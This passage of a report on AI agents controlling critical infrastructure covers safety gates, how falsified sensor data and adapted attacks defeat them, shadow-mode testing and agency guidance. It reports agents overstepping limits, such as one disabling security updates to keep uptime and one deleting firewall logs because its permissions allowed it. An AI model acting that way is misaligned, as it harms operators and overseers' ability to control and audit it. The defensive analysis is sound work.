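| Forecasting network | Trials with a predicted breach | Breaches prevented |
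|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 |

Gopali and colleagues conclude that TimesFM did best because it prevented breaches in five of 15 trials, compared with four for LSTM and two for the third network. But the three networks did not all predict breaches in the same trials. In the tenth trial, TimesFM predicted a peak of 1,119 millimetres, while the other two predicted less than 970. TimesFM therefore had more predicted breaches to prevent, and it failed to prevent three of them, whereas LSTM prevented all four of its own.

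A "prevented breach" was also only a change in the forecast. The program used a simple formula to subtract the water that would have been drained, and nobody drained a real tank or ran a full simulation of the plant. Every version tested included the check, so the trials can't show how many breaches the check itself prevented.

Two of TimesFM's five successes came from trials that imitated a drifting or noisy sensor. If the sensor was wrong and the real level was normal, draining the tank would have been a mistake. The forecast used the same readings that had prompted the language model to act, so it couldn't show whether the sensor was wrong.

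### A gate needs evidence of its own

The same problem can defeat even a gate with a very good model of the plant. In the earlier example, an intruder changed the reported tank level from 2.60 to 4.40 metres. Suppose the agent then proposes to slow the pump to 20 litres per second while the town draws 60. Because the gate uses the same false reading as the agent, it starts from 4.40 metres, predicts a level of 3.68 metres in half an hour and accepts the proposal. The real level would fall to 1.88 metres.

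Xia measured how much this matters, using the simulated grid with 26 solar installations described earlier. Each request would raise the limit on how much power some of the installations could export, and Xia chose requests that would bring the voltage within about 1% of its own limit or over it. The study ran 1,654 such cases through several gates.

The ordinary gate estimates the grid's current state, simulates the change and runs statistical tests for bad data. In the false-data trials, it approved 95% of the unsafe requests because readings from the solar installations had been falsified; without the attack, it would have rejected 99% of them. The statistical tests failed because the grid had few other measurements to check those readings against. A typical attack raised the main warning statistic by 0.9, but a rise of about 30 was needed to set off the alarm.

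Xia's alternative takes readings from four smart meters that the attacker can't alter, at the places where the request should raise the voltage most. It approves the request only if, at every meter $j$,

$$y_j + \Delta\hat v_j \le V_{\max}$$

where $y_j$ is the measured voltage, $\Delta\hat v_j$ the predicted rise and $V_{\max}$ the limit. It then applies a quarter or half of the change as a trial and compares the real response with the predicted one.

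| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| New readings from the attacked solar installations | 82% | 18% |
| Smart meters used only to check the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters used in the formula, plus the trial step | 3% | 22% |

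A stricter gate that relied on the same data was a poor substitute for independent evidence. Even with its wider margin, it let through more than a fifth of the unsafe requests, and it blocked every safe one. The smart-meter check refused 22% of safe requests, which is also a drawback, but all of these requests were close to the limit. Xia found that the check almost never refuses requests further from the limit.

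How the gate uses the independent readings also matters. When Xia added them to the grid estimate along with all the other data, the false solar readings largely outweighed them. With both gates tuned to refuse the same share of safe requests, the gate using the estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the gate checking the independent readings directly approved 8%.

The 3% figure also applies only to false data designed for the ordinary gate. Xia then tried attacks designed for the new one. In the most successful, the solar installations reported that they were already producing nearly their maximum, so the gate predicted only a small further rise and approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the export limits the operator had set instead of the reported output, but attacks adapted to the repaired gate still got 20% of unsafe requests approved.

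The honest error described earlier, a solar installation recorded on the wrong phase, was another weakness because the smart meters' records contained the same error. With this error present, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the new gate approved 12%.

The pumping station could apply the same method with a separately wired pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank. The gauge would show 2.60 metres, and the gate would block the command to slow the pump. But if the intruder also lowered the reported demand from 60 to 20, the gate would predict that the level would hold at 2.60 and allow the command. The gate would therefore have to calculate demand itself, from the pump's actual flow and how fast the independent gauge's reading falls. Trying a small reduction in flow first would also help, because if the water level then fell much faster than predicted, something in the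 calculation would be wrong.

### Does the check have to be compulsory?

When Xia applied the new gate to the decisions the Claude models had made without one, it removed seven voltage violations and added none.

In another experiment, Xia gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 the gate as a tool. When its use was optional, Haiku called it in 93% of trials and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests each, Haiku committed 10 violations when the gate was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, while Sonnet committed 11 and 14. Almost all the remaining violations were actions the gate had wrongly approved. For models that already check carefully, a more accurate gate would help more than a stricter requirement to use it.

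Xia also ran a simple script that never called the gate. The script caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was compulsory, though in the compulsory case the script released no power. A utility can't be sure that its agent will always behave like the careful models, especially after a change of model or a hostile message, so the gate should be compulsory.

The study simulated one network at single moments in time, and Xia designed both the gate and the attacks. Reading the smart meters could also take minutes, which is acceptable for an occasional change to a solar installation's limit but too slow for an agent that acts every minute. The pumping station would therefore need a gauge that reports continuously.

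### How does this compare with functional safety?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers the control and protection systems people's safety depends on. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, defines four integrity levels, each with a permitted range of dangerous failure rates. At the lowest level, a safety function that operates continuously may have between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour, or roughly one every 11 to 114 years.

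If one action in 10,000 is unsafe, as assumed throughout, the pumping station's agent takes 0.006 unsafe actions an hour. If a gate stops 99% of them, the remaining rate is

$$0.006 \times (1 - 0.99) = 0.00006 = 6 \times 10^{-5}$$

or about one every two years. This is still six times the upper end of the range for the lowest level. To reach that upper end, the gate would have to stop 99.83% of unsafe actions. To show this with 95% confidence, the utility would have to test it on about 1,800 independent unsafe actions without letting one through. The 421 in Rafy's experiment would be too few even if the simulated grid had been perfectly realistic.

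This comparison is rough. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, and an unsafe action isn't the same as a dangerous failure, because the next run may correct it before anyone is harmed. The figures in IEC 61508 apply to a defined safety function and mainly describe random hardware faults. For software mistakes, the standard mainly sets requirements for how engineers design and test the software, because these mistakes, like many made by language models, don't occur at random.

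A utility could solve the problem by adding a second gate that fails independently of the first. If the second gate also stopped 99% of the unsafe actions that reached it, the rate would fall to $6 \times 10^{-7}$ an hour, below the range for the lowest level. But if both gates read the same faulty level sensor, the second may approve every action that the first wrongly approved.

Xia notes that safety standards deal with such common causes by requiring diversity and independence. Xia also cites a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written versions of a program failed together more often than expected by chance. A second gate at the station should therefore have its own sensor and preferably a different method of calculation.

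## What should an organisation establish before giving a model a high-stakes task?

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), CISA and four other cybersecurity agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, which rules out high-stakes tasks. A utility that still wants an agent to help operate its pumps would have to show that limits and safeguards have made the agent's part of the job low-risk. It can do this in ten steps, and at several of them the right decision may be to stop.

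### What the official guidance covers

The main text for industrial plants is still the joint guidance of December 2025 from CISA, ASD and their partners. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its risks, how developers build it securely and what staff need to learn.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain, including the business case, the plant's data, the role of suppliers and the difficulties of integration.
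3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks, with clear responsibilities and thorough tests.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can monitor an AI system, bypass it and respond when it fails.

The agencies say that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions, by which they mean decisions about physical safety in systems that can harm people or property. For other decisions in plants, they advise caution and limits on active control without a person in the loop, but they don't rule it out.

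At the pumping station, safety decisions are hard to separate from routine ones. The agent would use the same tool to choose between 55 and 58 litres per second on an ordinary morning as it would when deciding whether to exceed the limit on a clamped main because the fire brigade needs pressure. The utility should therefore treat every set-point as a possible safety decision unless the PLC keeps it within a harmless range.

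ASD and its partners wrote the May 2026 guidance for office IT and refer plant operators to the December text. The May guidance restricts use to low-risk tasks until security practices, tests and standards mature. In July, ASD (2026) encouraged organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. Neither the May nor the July text specifies how low the failure rate must be before an organisation goes further, so the utility has to choose a threshold and defend it.

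### Ten steps and the evidence for each

| Step | Evidence that completes it | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask whether conventional automation would do | A comparison with the best simple rule on the same recorded days | CISA, ASD |
| 2. List hazards and irreversible actions | The worst effect of each tool and the time before it does harm | ASD |
| 3. Set the lowest sufficient authority level | Forbidden actions that fail when someone tries them with the agent's credentials | ASD |
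| 4. Name an accountable person | A signed decision, and a named operator on every shift who may stop the agent | CISA, ASD |
| 5. Run in shadow mode | Enough trials, counted by rules that the utility fixed beforehand | CISA, for testing in general |
| 6. Widen authority in stages | Separate results and a separate decision for each stage | ASD |
| 7. Rehearse manual operation and shutdown | Timed drills by every operator | CISA, for fallbacks and procedures |
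| 8. Log and report incidents | One past action reconstructed from the logs alone | CISA, ASD |
| 9. Retest after every change of model, prompt or tool | Results for the exact version in use | ASD |
| 10. Fix in advance what withdraws authority | Written thresholds that take effect automatically | CISA, ASD |

### Is a language model needed?

If a simple rule controls the pump as well as the agent does, the utility should use the rule, because it is cheaper to test and behaves the same way every day. The utility should compare the two against targets that nobody can adjust later. In its fictional example of a failing generator, CISA sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs before the project starts. ASD adds that organisations can sometimes reduce or eliminate a low-value process instead of automating it.

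Suppose the engineer tests a simple level rule on last year's readings and finds that it would have kept the tank between 2.5 and 4.5 metres on 340 days. The other 25 days all involved information the rule couldn't use, such as a notice that a crew would close a main. The case for the agent therefore depends on those 25 days. If an operator needs ten minutes to turn each notice into a new limit for the PLC, the agent would save about four hours of work a year.

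A telecoms company that receives hundreds of such notices a day could have a much stronger case for using an agent. The utility might still want the agent for faster responses at night, but it should state this as the goal and measure whether the agent achieves it.

### What could go wrong, and can anyone undo it?

ASD recommends classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, potential impact and whether they can be reversed. It also recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in the way parts of a system interact. Engineers using STPA ask whether harm could follow if a controller gives a command, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or keeps it in force for too long.

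All four apply to `set_pump_flow`. A flow of 95 litres per second can break a clamped main, and leaving the flow unchanged after a burst can empty the tank. A late increase may not help the fire brigade. A flow that was right in the morning can overfill the tank at night.

| Action | Worst effect | Time before harm | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the flow far too low in the morning | The town loses its water | About 45 minutes to the low-level alarm | Yes, while water remains |
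| Cut a high flow abruptly | A pressure wave bursts the main | Seconds | No |
| Exceed the limit on a clamped main | The clamp fails | Unknown | No |
| Start the pump again and again | The motor overheats | One run of the agent | No |
| Open the neighbouring town's valve | The neighbour runs short | Depends on its own tank | The valve can close, but the water has gone |

If the utility has no fixed limit to prevent the pressure wave, it should remove the tool.

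The agent's instructions can be a hazard too. ASD describes an agent that disables security updates to avoid restarts because its goal is to maximise a system's uptime. An agent told to save electricity at the station might let the tank run low every evening while it waits for the cheaper night tariff. The level would stay within its limits, but very little water would be left for a fire.

### Authority and accountability

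The utility should give the agent the lowest authority level that achieves the goal. If the goal is to read notices faster, "recommend" is enough. ASD adds that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Permissions also need regular checks. In a scenario that ASD describes, a company gives a procurement agent broad access and reviews its permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually begin to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent made every change. At the station, the engineer could repeat the test with forbidden actions every month.

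If no named person is in charge, the utility, the software supplier and the installer can each assume that another is watching. CISA wants them all to agree on their roles in advance and points out that people remain responsible for functional safety. The utility could have its head of operations sign the decision, but somebody whose career depends on the agent's success would be a poor choice.

The head of operations won't always be awake, so the operator on each shift also needs permission to stop the agent without asking. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that a CISA alert of 30 November 2026 gave similar advice for attacks, urging organisations to designate who may contain them.

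The supplier's contract should support these people. CISA recommends that suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should also decide when to switch AI features on and off, and ask whether the product can run without a constant connection to the supplier.

### How shadow mode works

In shadow mode, the agent proposes actions based on live data, but the harness executes none of them. The operator or the existing rule still controls the pump. The utility can then count how many proposals would have been unsafe, without risk to the town.

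CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic systems that may include real hardware, and only then in production. The utility could start with a simulated tank, then use a spare PLC, before connecting the agent to the station's live readings.

During the trial, the harness should hold no credentials for the live PLC, so that a configuration mistake can't move real water. Developers of the most advanced models have a similar problem. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that in October US agencies urged them to better secure their test environments.

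The utility has to define what counts as an unsafe proposal before the trial begins. The definition could include any set-point that breaks a current limit, changes the flow too quickly or would take the actual level out of range within half an hour. If the engineer writes the definition afterwards, she may be tempted to excuse proposals she has already seen.

The engineer should compare the model's proposals with readings from the separately wired pressure gauge, because agreement with the operator isn't a good enough test. If the model and the operator both rely on the same faulty level sensor, they can agree on the wrong flow. Xia found this problem with automatic checks on a power grid.

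Shadow mode also can't show what happens after the agent makes a mistake. If the agent proposes 5 litres per second while the operator keeps the pump at 55, the next prompt still shows a normal tank level, so the agent never has to recover from its error. The simulated tank can test this because the harness carries out every command there. In shadow mode, the harness should return "recorded, not executed" instead of "accepted", or the pump will seem to the agent not to respond to its commands.

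### How many trials are enough?

If each action is unsafe with probability $p$ and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing no unsafe action in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a bound of one in 10,000, this gives the earlier figure of 30,000 actions. The trial gets longer if the agent makes mistakes:

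| Unsafe actions found | 95% upper bound | Actions needed for a bound of one in 10,000 | Days at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 | 21 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 | 33 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 | 44 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 | 54 |

The utility must choose the length of the trial beforehand. An agent that is unsafe once in 10,000 actions has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. If the utility restarts the count after each failure, that agent has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts, and will eventually pass if the utility keeps trying. The utility can justifiably restart the count after a real repair, but it should keep the earlier failures in the record so that the head of operations can see how many attempts the agent took.

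The formula is also valid only if somebody notices every unsafe proposal. If the engineers who review the log find a share $c$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(cn)$. The trial takes 23 days if they find nine in ten, but five months if they find 13.6%, the rate at which testers caught dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. An automatic check against the written definition would help, and the engineers could then concentrate on the cases it can't decide.

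The least realistic assumption is that the answers are independent. Two prompts a minute apart share nearly all of the past hour's record, so 1,440 good answers in a day may amount to far fewer separate tests. If a whole day counts as one trial, 21 good days show only that fewer than about 13% of days contain an unsafe action. To get that limit below one day in 1,000, the utility would need about 3,000 good days, or more than eight years.

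### Why do quiet days prove little about emergencies?

A trial measures the agent's performance only in the conditions that occur during it. Suppose a main bursts about once a year and the emergency lasts two hours. An agent that acts unsafely in every minute of the emergency, but never at other times, takes 120 unsafe actions a year. That is about one in every 4,400 actions, more than twice the utility's limit. A three-week trial has only about a 6% chance of including a burst, so the agent would have about a 94% chance of passing.

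The trial would also include only one or two of the year's 25 unusual notices, although the whole case for the agent depends on them. Rescorla points out more generally that a model that behaves properly in tests can still misbehave later, because nobody can reliably predict how it will respond to new inputs.

The utility should therefore test each kind of emergency separately and apply the 3/n rule to each. If the agent handles 30 simulated bursts without a failure, its failure rate in bursts could still be nearly 10%. To lower that bound to 1%, it would need to handle 300 without a failure. At 25 seconds per answer, 300 two-hour bursts would take a little over ten days on one copy of the agent, or about a day on ten copies. The bursts would have to differ in size, place and time of day, because 300 repeats of one burst would mainly measure the randomness in the model's answers.

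The US Department of Energy's office for cybersecurity and emergency response (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have built Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other OT. CESER (2026) describes two approaches to such tests. In "configuration transfer", the tester changes one or more components, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario harder until the model fails.

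At the station, the engineer could increase a simulated burst from 20 to 140 litres per second in small steps, and delay the level readings by one minute, then five, then twenty. A result such as "safe up to a delay of eight minutes" would be more useful than an average score, because the harness could then stop the agent when the delay reaches five minutes. CESER's announcement reports no results, so it supports this way of testing but not any particular model.

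### Widening authority in stages

An agent that passes in shadow mode has not yet controlled anything. ASD recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy gradually, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce them. Each stage should limit the damage a failure could cause.

Suppose the utility lets the agent act alone from midnight to 5 a.m., when the town draws 10 litres per second, and the PLC accepts only flows between 5 and 15 litres per second. If the tank starts at 3.5 metres, even the worst permitted flow takes more than five and a half hours to bring the level to 2.5 or 4.5 metres, so the morning operator can correct whatever the agent did. A fire or a burst pipe would make this calculation wrong, so the PLC would still have to take over if the level left its range.

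The limits and the tank keep the agent's work in those hours low-risk, whatever the model does. But a simple rule would do the job equally well, so the stage is worthwhile only as preparation for work the rule can't do. Success at night also wouldn't qualify the agent for the morning, when demand is six times as high. That would require another trial and another signed decision.

### Rehearsing without the agent

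An agent can stop working because its supplier has an outage, a cable breaks or the utility runs out of credit. CISA and four allied agencies warn that attackers may cause such a failure deliberately. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes a "denial-of-tokens" attack, in which someone uses up an organisation's supply of tokens, the pieces of text by which suppliers measure and charge for use. The attacker may do this through the organisation's public AI tool.

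If each prompt at the station has 20,000 tokens, the agent reads about 29 million tokens a day, most of them repeated from earlier prompts. If the utility's billing chatbot draws on the same account, a stranger could exhaust the account by flooding the chatbot with questions, which would stop the pump agent. The utility should use separate accounts, but they wouldn't help during a supplier's outage. The agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready.

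Operators have to practise the written fallback. In a drill, the utility could switch off the agent without warning and time how long the operator takes to reach stable manual control. In the hydrant example, an on-call operator who needs 12 minutes to reach the controls and 7 to understand the situation has only 2 of the 21 minutes left to act, so the PLC's simple rule has to take over first.

Every operator should complete the drill, including those who work only nights. CISA also recommends that the plant's existing safety and incident procedures cover the AI system's failures and the ways to bypass or replace it. The utility should rehearse a longer period without the agent too. If it couldn't manage for a month without the agent, it would find it very hard to switch the agent off when something went wrong.

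### Logs and incident reports

An engineer has to be able to work out what happened from the log, without asking the agent. CISA recommends recording inputs and outputs with timestamps and giving the AI an identity separate from those of people and other machines. If the agent uses an operator's login, an engineer can't tell from the log whether the operator or the agent changed the flow.

The organisation should ensure that the agent cannot edit the log. ASD describes an agent with permission to install updates that is also asked to "clean up" the firewall logs, and deletes them because its permissions allow it. ASD recommends giving agents no write access to logs. According to MeriTalk, CISA's alert of 30 November recommends keeping logs in a separate, tamper-protected system.

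To check the log, the utility could pick a random minute from the past month and ask an engineer who wasn't on duty to reconstruct the prompt, the model's reply, the command the harness sent and the command the PLC received. If she can't do this for a minute of normal operation, she probably won't be able to do it after an accident.

The incident reports should also include blocked and rejected actions. These actions do no harm, but they show how often the safeguards were needed, and ASD recommends reviewing them as a priority. The utility should send its reports to the supplier, because other towns may use the same model. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

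### When something changes

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and equipment that was tested. Tools are especially easy to add because, as Rescorla notes, developers only have to tell the model that they exist. An engineer could give the agent access to a new valve in an afternoon, and the earlier trials would not cover it.

Frequent changes can make testing impractical. If the supplier replaces the model every month and each version needs 21 days in shadow mode, the agent can work for only about nine days a month. The contract should therefore let the utility keep a tested version and should require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. When the utility has to install an urgent security update, it can return the agent to shadow mode and let the simple rule run the pump for 21 days.

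The utility could save time by keeping its simulated emergencies and rerunning all of them after any change, even a new sentence in the instructions. If it changed one thing at a time, it could tell which change caused a new failure. It should also repeat the full trial when it adopts a new model or tool.

### What should withdraw the agent's authority?

An organisation has to set thresholds for stopping an agent before it starts work, because people find it hard to stop a system that has performed well for months. CISA recommends thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and ASD recommends automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

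The organisation should withdraw the model's authority immediately after certain events. At the station, these would include an executed action that broke a limit, a failed independent gauge, a missing log or an untested change of model.

The organisation should set a weekly number of blocked proposals at which it will withdraw the agent, because even an acceptable agent will produce a few. At one unsafe proposal in 10,000, the harness would block about one a week. If the proposals are independent, it would block four or more by chance in only about one week in 50. If the rate rose to five in 10,000, it would block four or more in about three-quarters of weeks. A threshold of four a week would therefore catch a large deterioration quickly and cause about one false alarm a year. After any withdrawal, the agent should go back to shadow mode until the head of operations signs a new decision.

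### What does the law require?

These agencies' guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will make some of the same precautions compulsory. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that controls a town's water might well qualify, but one that drafts replies to billing questions wouldn't. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. Organisations that use these systems will have to monitor them, keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee them. A utility that builds its own agent may count as both provider and user. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

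In the United States, operators mainly have to follow sector rules that apply whatever software they use. Owners and operators of the main power grid must meet reliability standards on access to critical computer systems, changes to those systems and incident reporting. Nuclear regulations reserve a reactor's controls for licensed operators, which leaves little room for an agent that acts alone. Water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their systems, including their computers, at least every five years and prepare an emergency response plan. The invented utility serves a town of 15,000, so it would have this duty if it were American, and an agent with access to the pump would belong in the assessment.

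These sector rules don't tell a utility how to test a language model. CISA notes that current AI standards mainly fit office IT and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for operational technology (OT). A utility could therefore follow every binding rule and still have no good evidence that its agent is safe. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court might treat the utility's failure to follow guidance as a sign of carelessness.

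### The decision at the pumping station

Suppose the agent made 30,240 proposals during the utility's 21-day trial, and the engineers found two that were unsafe. On the ninth day it proposed 90 litres per second when the limit was 70, because the operator's message had dropped out of the prompt. On the seventeenth day it relied on a level reading that was 40 minutes old. With two failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 4,800, so the agent misses the target of one in 10,000.

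The engineers also gave the agent last year's 25 unusual notices. It transferred 24 correctly to the form and entered the wrong date on one. With so few notices, its actual error rate could be as high as 18%.

The head of operations decides that the agent will not control the pump. The PLC will run the simple level rule with fixed limits. The engineer removes `set_pump_flow` and the valve tool from the harness and deletes its PLC credentials. The agent keeps read-only access to a copy of the levels and flows, so it can help explain an unusual night.

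For notices, the agent's authority level is "recommend". It fills in the form, and an operator reads the original notice, phones the contractor and enters the limit in the PLC herself. She will do this about 25 times a year, so she has time to do it properly. A false or misread notice can still cause harm if she misses the error, but the agent can't act on it alone.

The utility could repair both faults by storing temporary limits in the PLC and rejecting old readings. It would then have to repeat the trial, add 300 simulated bursts and begin with the restricted hours at night. The head of operations sees no reason to pay for this, because the simple rule already handles ordinary days. She will review the decision in a year and cancel the contract if the agent then costs more than the few hours of work it saves.
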